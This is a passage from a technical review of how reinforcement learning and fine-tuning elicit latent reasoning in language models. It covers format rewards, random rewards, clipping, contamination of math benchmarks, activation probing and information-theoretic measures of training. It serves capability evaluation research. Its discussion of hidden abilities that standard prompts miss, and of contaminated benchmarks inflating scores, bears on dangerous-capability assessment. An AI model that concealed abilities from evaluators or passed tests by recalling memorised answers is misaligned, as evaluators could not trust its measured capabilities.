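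| Method | 1.5B, MATH500 (%) | 1.5B, average (%) | 7B, MATH500 (%) | 7B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 36.0 | 17.6 | 51.0 | 22.4 |
| One official example | 34.6 | 14.2 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| Four official examples | 49.8 | 18.0 | 59.2 | 21.7 |
| Sail problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| Training on the sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

Putting one example in the 7B model's prompt produces 87% of the gain from training on MATH500 and 84% of the average gain. The model scores higher with the prompt than with training on three of the six tests (Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025). The model itself wrote the solution in the example, so the example is very unlikely to have supplied mathematics that the model lacked. For the 1.5B model, the prompt produces only 63% of the gain on MATH500 and 45% of the average gain, so training does something for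 the smaller model that this prompt does not.

The choice of example matters a lot. With the four official examples, the 7B model's average was slightly lower than with none, but a different example could raise it to 37.4%. A tester who followed the developers' recipe would have seen an improvement on MATH500 but little sign that the model could reach that average.

Starting a model's answer with even one chosen word can improve its accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, noticed that Qwen3-4B-Base consistently began its answers with "Alright" after ordinary RLVR. They forced the model without RLVR to begin the same way and let it write the rest. Its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RLVR.

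The trained model then chose the next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, about 4% of positions, while the untrained model wrote everything else. This raised pass@1 to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Using the untrained model's own preferred token at such positions gave only 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit either. So on hard problems, the trained model's later choices contribute more than its opening. This agrees with the one-problem experiment, where the format reward produced a small share of the AIME gain.

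### What changes inside the model

The controls so far compare scores. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features, for instance as a line break or an arithmetic sign. Separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, so the researchers trained one dictionary on activations from all 13 saved versions of the model, which gave each feature the same meaning throughout training.

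The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on mathematics problems for 600 steps. The reward required a correct answer in a specified wrapper. Only about ten of the dictionary's 12,288 features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

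Strict accuracy, which requires the wrapper, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy, which ignores it, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Du and colleagues then added the features that training had strengthened to the untrained model's activations. Strict accuracy reached 19.2%, which on such a small test is not clearly different from the trained model's 17.5%. Adding random directions had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the formatting features cause the change in strict scores. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, which barely improved in this run.

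To test whether training had made new problems solvable, the researchers picked 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5% of its answers were correct, so it could already solve these problems, though not reliably. GSM8K is easy compared with AIME, so the result may not carry over to problems at the edge of a model's ability.

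The 600-step run had levelled off because its learning rate, the size of each update, was shrinking by design. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to the same 40.8%, so most of the strict gain still came from better formatting. Judging from the confidence intervals for the earlier scores, the test had about 120 problems, so the lenient gain was roughly 13 more correct answers. This suggests a modest improvement in reasoning, but one run on so few problems cannot measure it precisely.

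Du and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its lenient GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the untrained model's. Training may therefore help the model continue a calculation it could already begin, an effect that a fixed addition to its activations cannot reproduce.

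Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reached a similar conclusion with another model, OLMo-2-1B. They trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's activations, and these worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training. Another classifier could tell early from late versions of the model using activations at the final answer token, but it did hardly better than chance using activations at the reasoning steps.

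### Trivial repair or elicitation

It is reasonable to call most of the gain from training on one problem trivial. Rewarding any readable answer produced four fifths of it on MATH500, and dropping an unsuitable template had a similar effect. This undermines the claim that one problem released 37 points' worth of hidden reasoning. Anyone who reports a gain from reinforcement learning should therefore compare it with the untrained model under its best known prompt. But this doesn't show that training only repaired format, because the outcome reward added 7.4 points on MATH500 beyond the format reward and accounted for most of the gain on AIME 2024.

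The other response is that fixing the format is itself elicitation. The untrained model could solve many more problems than its score of 36.0% indicated, and a small intervention brought this out. A low score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, even when the cause of the low score is as mundane as formatting. It doesn't follow that the model has a lot of reasoning ability that only training can bring out.

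These two positions are compatible, because one concerns the source of the gain and the other the accuracy of the original measurement. For an evaluator, the practical difference is how easily someone else could get the better result. Someone who reads "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" already has the answer, however the marking program scores it, while someone who gets a page of repeated words has to change the prompt, which takes little skill if a better prompt is known. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the elicitation gap between the standard prompt and one-problem training is 28.2 points, but it is 3.8 points when measured from the prompt containing the sail problem.

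## Gains from random rewards, and test problems seen in pretraining

A format reward depends on what the model wrote, though not on whether the answer is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested a reward that depended on neither. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided the reward for each answer by coin toss. After 300 steps, the model's MATH500 score had risen by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

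### Coin tosses and wrong answers

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. The training objective had no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. The untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt. Shao and colleagues changed only the reward, except in the run that used the sail problem alone:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
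| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, training on the sail problem only | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

To test a wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. This could still reinforce some useful behavior, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, and the model had to finish its solution and state an answer to earn the reward.

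Random rewards have neither advantage. Many of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, but this doesn't help, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average and so penalises the unrewarded answers, which are correct about as often. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually produced gains of about 15 to 20 points, even though at 0.001 only about one of the 64 groups in a step would contain a rewarded answer. With a probability of zero, the model did not change, because identical rewards give no signal.

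The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps, and by 4.9 points on the AMC competition problems. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only when correct answers earned the reward. Random rewards either didn't help the Llama models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the sail problem with ten models. It worked well on Qwen models but often didn't improve the others.

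### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for behavior that distinguished Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the other models. They found that 65% of its MATH500 answers contained Python code, although it could not run code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then wrote the program's output itself, correct to 15 decimal places, and concluded that the answer was 3√13. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

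Making the model write more code also helped. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 8.2%. The format reward, given for boxed answers, stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the researchers withheld it from answers containing Python. The wrong-answer reward still helped on MATH500 under the same restriction, so code is not the only useful habit. Rewarding the model merely for not repeating itself also helped.

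Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, which limits how far one round of training can usefully shift a token's probability. In their runs, the limit was 20% of that probability, up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Lucky rewards can therefore push the token all the way up, while unlucky ones stop pushing it down at 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 soon reaches a limit in both directions, at 0.016 and 0.024. Averaged over many random rewards, the effect is to make the model's already likely outputs more likely. This helps only if those outputs lead to right answers, as writing code does for Qwen2.5-Math.

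To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Averaged over several random seeds (separate runs with different random choices), models trained with clipping improved consistently, while those trained without it did not meaningfully improve. But some individual runs without clipping also reached high scores. Two of the three methods also involved one-eighth as many updates, so those runs had less opportunity to improve. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

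Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. When they trained the same model on the same data, again with random rewards, scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

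The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because it compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the larger part has no consistent direction, so it tends to cancel out over many updates, while a small bias can accumulate. Together with the occasional high scores that Shao and colleagues saw, the runs without clipping show that clipping is not necessary for a gain, though it may still make gains more frequent.

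### Test problems in the pretraining data

MATH500 is older than the Qwen2.5 models, and its problems and solutions are available online. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had memorised it. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and let it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly:

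| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. With only part of each question and no template, it answered more problems correctly than Shao and colleagues recorded with the whole question and the default prompt. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after the model's release, it answered only 2.0% of the truncated problems correctly. These results are strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test problems.

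Random rewards could work on some tests and not on others because the model saw some of the test problems in pretraining. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The comparison is rough because both tests are small.

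Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers are often long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give hardly any signal. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero:

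reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 expressions and tested on another 300, in separate experiments with 5-step and 10-step expressions. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-step expressions, which faded on the 10-step ones. Reversing the correct reward made performance collapse.

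Wu and colleagues considered two hypotheses, that Qwen was recalling answers or that it was good enough at mathematics to benefit from random rewards. They concluded that the experiment ruled out the second. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the new test differs from MATH500 in more ways than being new. Long decimal arithmetic needs precise calculation and little choice of method, so a habit such as setting a problem up in code may not help. The training problems also changed. The experiment does show that random rewards don't improve this model on every kind of mathematics.

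Qwen2.5-Math-7B also seems to do more than recall answers. Shao and colleagues report that it remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar test problems, although it stopped writing code when they retold a problem as a different story. Its accuracy on the changed problems could come from a memorised method, but not from memorised answers, which would be wrong for the new numbers.

The contamination matters for the one-problem result because its headline gain was on MATH500. That result used the 1.5B model, which Alibaba pretrained on the same data as the 7B model, though a smaller model may have memorised less. Minerva Math is a cleaner test, because the 7B model could complete only one of its 272 problems from memory. Training on the sail problem raised the 1.5B model's score on Minerva Math by more than 20 points, and the format reward reproduced about two-thirds of that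 gain. Recall of test problems probably doesn't explain the remaining third, although this kind of check detects only word-for-word memory.

### A search for the memory inside the model

If the model already had the answers, something must have kept it from giving them before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with random, wrong-answer or format rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Over 150 steps of training with wrong-answer rewards, the perplexity of MATH500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the question and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose.

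They then copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one at different layers and measured how much of the improved accuracy this restored. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored facts, restored more than copying the output of the attention heads. The effect stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers, they could raise or lower the model's scores on the tests they considered contaminated.

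These interventions are good evidence that the region matters for the gain, but weaker evidence that it holds memorised answers. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model had only learned a better way of working. They also treated Minerva Math as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, but the truncated-problem test found almost no word-for-word memory of it. The comparison with Llama helps little, because random rewards do not improve Llama and so there is no gain to locate.

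Yan and colleagues' results on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated test, are more informative. The model improved slightly there, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest this small gain came from better formatting or latent ability. So even in their account, memory doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Stronger models and random rewards

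Chen and colleagues proposed that what matters is how often the model is already right. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. Correct rewards would give these answers a certain total push, while random rewards on average give them none. The expected loss, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

c × (G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. A model that is usually right therefore loses less from random rewards, and its training should be steadier.

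Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way. When they switched to harder training problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, but the distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B still improved.

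These runs show that gains from random rewards are not peculiar to Qwen2.5-Math. They don't rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues say that the distilled model's base and teacher both show signs of it on MATH500. The formula gives the same loss of 1.75 when only two of the 16 answers are correct, so the argument works only for models that are right more than half the time. More importantly, the formula measures what a model loses compared with correct rewards. That may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

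*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers it an open question why random rewards produce gains, because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also partly compatible. Wu and colleagues, for instance, combine memorisation with clipping. A model gives the tokens of a memorised answer a high probability, and clipping would favour those tokens.

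### Random rewards on newly generated problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect develops as a model learns, using checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in training) of the 7B model OLMo-2. Its developers first trained it on a broad collection of text, mostly from the web, and then on a smaller, selected mixture with more material aimed at particular tasks, a phase called mid-training. Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoints for 500 steps on automatically generated school-level word problems, with either correct or random rewards. The problems resemble familiar ones, but a model is unlikely to have seen these exact questions with their answers.

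A checkpoint's initial score was a poor guide to what training could achieve. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5%. With correct rewards and the same training procedure, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for the property in which they differ. They define it as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A in 𝔄 of E_U[J(A_B(θ₀; U))]

Here θ₀ is the initial checkpoint, J is the score on the task, B is the training budget, 𝔄 is the set of permitted training procedures, A is one of those procedures, and U is the randomness in a training run. Reachability is the best expected score that any permitted procedure can achieve within the budget (strictly a supremum, which procedures might only approach). Subtracting the current score J(θ₀) gives the possible improvement, which, like an elicitation gap, depends on the permitted procedures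 and the budget.

Random-reward training is one permitted procedure, so its average gain is a lower bound on the possible improvement. It is special because its rewards contain no information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove this by showing that replacing the correct answers with any others leaves the probabilities of the training runs unchanged, as long as nobody uses the answers to decide when to stop or which run to keep.

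They distinguish three stages in how OLMo-2 responds to training:

- **Dormant.** Neither reward helps. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the average gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- **Receptive.** Correct rewards help but random ones barely do. At the end of the first phase, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3.
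- **Autodidactic,** or self-taught. Random rewards help as well. After another 5 billion tokens, in mid-training, they raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

The timing depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on a task that involved looking up invented facts, but to only 8.5% on the word problems. Random rewards also became more effective at later checkpoints on the lookup task and on Python programming. In the newer OLMo-3-7B, large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never got beyond the receptive stage.

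Results in the third stage vary more than its name implies. The average gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for the finished OLMo2-7B, though they also used a harder test.

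#### The same answers and rewards for two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues next tested whether the quality of a model's own answers explains its gains, as the argument about stronger models implies. They took the checkpoint from the end of the first phase and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and collected answers from each. They assigned random rewards to the answers once and then trained both checkpoints on identical sets. Each combination had 16 runs:

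| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Initial score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Both checkpoints received the same correct and incorrect answers with the same rewards, but the later checkpoint gained more from either set. The gain therefore depends partly on the model being trained, and not only on the answers it produces. The answers also matter, since those from the later checkpoint led to larger average gains for both checkpoints.

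The last two columns also show how misleading the best run can be. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run reached 80.0%, but its average gain was 4.5 points, for an average final score of only 18.0%. These answers were better training material for it than its own if judged by the best run, but much worse if judged by the average, which is the measure that defines reachability. Picking the best run also requires someone to mark the results, which brings back the information about correct answers that random rewards were meant to exclude. The 8.5% and 55% reached by the two equal-scoring checkpoints are also from best runs, so the difference in their average gains may be larger or smaller.

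#### Training without a problem to solve

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training problem with random tokens. A mid-training checkpoint started at 20.5% on the usual word problems. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 random-reward runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run ever scored above 23%.

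The training prompts contained no questions, so the model cannot have learned to solve problems from them. The instruction apparently led it to write something like a worked solution, and the random updates sometimes strengthened a useful way of writing one. Since the instruction also specified the answer format, part of the gain may come from correcting the format of the model's answers. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next token. They leave open whether training also raises pass@k and makes answers consistent across different wordings of the same question.

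### Recalled answers, recalled habits and usable skills

If a model improves when trained with random rewards, it can't have learned from those rewards which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from the model and the training prompts. Three different things could have improved, and some matter more than others to someone who wants to know what the model can do.

One is the recall of particular answers. It raises a test score without making the model better at new problems, and evaluators can detect it by testing with problems written or generated after pretraining. Much of the gain on MATH500 may come from recall, but the gains on Mao and colleagues' word problems are very unlikely to.

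A recalled habit, such as writing code or finishing an answer, carries over to new problems, at least those it suits. If such a habit causes the gain, a prompt may bring it out without training. The Python opening raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, 70% of the gain from random rewards. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points. The share of answers that the marking program could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so most of that gain did not come from better formatting.

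To count as a usable skill, an ability should hold up on new problems, under different wording and in most training runs. The experiments with random rewards have shown only the first of these. The distinction between habit and skill may matter less to someone assessing a dangerous ability than to a researcher, because a habit that reliably produces working answers is useful to whoever has the model. Training also doesn't need to succeed in every run, since a person who can check the results can train several copies and keep the best one.

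An evaluator learns much less when random rewards produce little or no gain. Random rewards added only 4.3 points to the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of its first training phase, and an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the model could barely do the word problems. But correct rewards added 79.5 points to the same checkpoint.

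## Measuring how much information the training adds

The reasoning about random rewards also applies to training that supplies very little information. If a model improves greatly after receiving a few bits, those bits are too few to describe the whole ability, so most of it must have been in the model already.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses this argument to conclude that pretraining sets the ceiling for all later training. It cites the finding that SFT on only 1,000 examples can raise a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview, and infers that the pretrained model already had the ability. But the number of examples is a poor measure of how much information the training adds. A thousand one-page solutions would fill several books, and a single example may provide a lot of information or almost none, depending on how well the model already predicts it.

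### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), which estimates how many bits of generalisable information a model absorbs from its training data.

The method relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record that label. This is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and 0.1 bits for 93%. This code length is also the loss that SFT reduces.

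The calculation for n labelled examples has five steps:

1. Record the code length of the first label under the untrained model, then train the model on that example.
2. Record the code length of the second label under the updated model, train on that example, and continue in this way through the whole set.
3. Add up the n code lengths.
4. Finish the training, with further passes through the data if they help, and measure the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind.
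5. Subtract n times this test loss from the sum.

In symbols,

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

where ℓ is the code length of label yᵢ for question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model after i − 1 examples, θ* is the final model and L_test is its test loss.

Donoway and colleagues explain the sum with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob each label in the shortest code that their current model allows, and both then train on it in the same way. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, so the sum is the number of bits it took to pass on the results of her training. The second term removes the bits that describe details of the labels that even the final model can't predict.

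Suppose the training set has 100 yes/no questions and the model starts by giving each answer a probability of one half. The table works out four invented cases:

| What happens in training | Sum of code lengths (bits) | 100 × final test loss (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss drops from 1 to 0.1 after two questions | 11.8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Loss drops from 1 to 0.1 after 20 questions | 28 | 10 | 18 |
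| Loss falls evenly from 1 to 0.1 over all 100 | about 55 | 10 | about 45 |
| The labels are coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first three models end up equally good, so their final scores can't show whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Two labels were enough for the first model, which suggests elicitation, while the third needed information from the whole set, which suggests teaching.

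The coin-toss case tests the method. With enough training, a model can memorise random labels, and its training loss may fall to zero. But EDL measures each label's code length before the model has trained on it, and earlier labels do not help predict later ones. New labels remain just as unpredictable after training, so the two terms cancel. If memorising makes the model overconfident on new questions, its test loss rises above 1 bit and EDL becomes negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average, but only if training updates do not, on average, make the model worse on new data.

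The second case shows a weakness of EDL, which can differ between training runs even when the model's initial knowledge is the same. If the learning rate is too low, a model that could have learned from two questions may need 20, which raises its EDL tenfold. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm and recommend using the same one in comparisons. A large improvement with a low EDL is therefore better evidence that a capability was latent than a high EDL is that it was absent.

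#### What a single label can reveal

A few labels can have a large effect because they may settle how the model should answer every later question. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be suitable responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One labelled example shows which kind of response the task requires, without having to explain addition.

A yes/no label can carry more than 1 bit if the answer is unlikely. Suppose a learner is choosing among eight equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. The answer "yes" has a probability of one eighth, so it carries 3 bits and identifies the rule. The answer "no" carries only about 0.2 bits and leaves seven rules. The average is about 0.54 bits. Two variables can't share more information than either one contains, so Donoway and colleagues overstate their case when they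 say that a label and the rule can share a lot of information even if the label's entropy, its average code length, is small. The argument for elicitation doesn't need this claim, since even one bit can improve a model's answers to thousands of questions.

#### Format and the growth of EDL

Learning an answer format can look like elicitation. If the labels all begin with "The answer is", the first few take many bits to encode because the model assigns those words low probability, but it learns the phrase quickly and its loss falls. Donoway and colleagues predict that the model will absorb a burst of information about the format early on, then learn the task itself more slowly. They recommend counting only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand. Without such a step, EDL would mix the two effects that the format-reward experiments were meant to separate.

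They also propose looking at how EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. In elicitation it should fall from the start, because the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs. In teaching it may rise at first. Their model of teaching is a task made up of K separate facts, where each training example concerns one of them at random and knowing a fact saves Δ bits on every question about it. The expected EDL per example is then

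(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

The last column of the table below applies this formula to 100 facts worth 1 bit each. The middle column continues the invented case in which the loss drops after two questions.

| Training examples | Elicitation (bits per example) | Teaching (bits per example) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Early in training, the model learns little that helps on new questions, because most of them concern facts it hasn't met. The amount of useful information it learns per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact, then falls as new examples mostly repeat old ones. Real skills are less tidy, and Donoway and colleagues present this simplified picture only as an illustration. Format can also blur the pattern by producing an early fall in EDL per example, even when the rest of the task is new to the model.

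### Experiments with EDL

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. It also reports that reaching comparable performance by teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information.

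The best evidence comes from an experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise in their theoretical paper. The researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written in operator notation, and then measured its training on the target task. Teaching the related skill first lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the EDL pattern from one of teaching to one of elicitation. Because the target task stayed the same, the difference can't be due to one task being easier to describe than another. The patterns held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and EDL fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the labels.

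Developers can also train adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Adapters began to perform worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, these thresholds are about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and a million bits in teaching. Donoway and colleagues regard the cause of the thresholds as an open question. Storage limits alone do not explain them, since a parameter that can store a bit in one kind of training should be able to store it in the other.

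These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to reinforcement learning needs further work, so there is no direct way yet to calculate it for the model trained on the sail problem.

### The bits in a reward

It is tempting to say that one-example training adds almost no information because it uses only one problem. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, offer a way to count. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers contain no useful signal until the checker marks them, so the relevant information is in the rewards. If a fraction q of the answers is correct, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

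H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when half the answers are correct. For k answers to a problem, the rewards carry at most k × H(q) bits.

Wang and colleagues' model wrote 1,024 answers per step, which gives these upper limits:

| Share of answers correct | Bits per reward | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (sail problem, untrained model) | 0.34 | about 350 |
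| 21.9% (circle problem, untrained model) | 0.76 | about 780 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1,024 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 83 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 99% accuracy, a step contains about ten wrong answers, and identifying them takes roughly 83 bits. The circle run produced about two million answers before reaching its best average. If 99% of them were correct, the rewards could have carried up to 160,000 bits. Much of this information would have been repetitive, and the calculation doesn't show how much the model retained. But training on one example can clearly provide more than one bit, and the rewards still provided information late in the run, after the model had mastered its problem.

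The number is much smaller if we count only the information in the one label the researchers supplied, the recorded solution. Based on how often the untrained model already gave the recorded answer, that answer contained 4 bits of information for the sail problem and about 2.2 bits for the circle problem. Everything else in the rewards came from the model trying the problem and the program comparing its answers with the recorded solution.

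The smaller number measures what the researchers had to know, but it doesn't limit what the model can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with a network that couldn't play chess, and it learned from a short set of rules and many games against itself. So supplying only one problem and one answer doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the ability. The larger number does limit what the model can learn about correctness, but 160,000 bits could still teach it a good deal.

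### Training a handful of parameters

Restricting how many parameters can change puts a tighter limit on how much information training can add, because training can't store more than those parameters can hold, however many rewards the model receives.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applied this idea to fine-tuning. In the best case, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. Across several kinds of task and families of models, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, rising slowly at first,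 then steeply, then leveling off.

Morris and colleagues pushed the number lower with reinforcement learning. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves each of a model's large matrices of parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA trains about three million parameters in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their version, TinyLoRA, replaces a matrix W with

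W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W itself and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many layers can share them. In the main experiments, the correction could use only the two strongest directions of each matrix, so it mostly adjusted how the model combines what it already computes.

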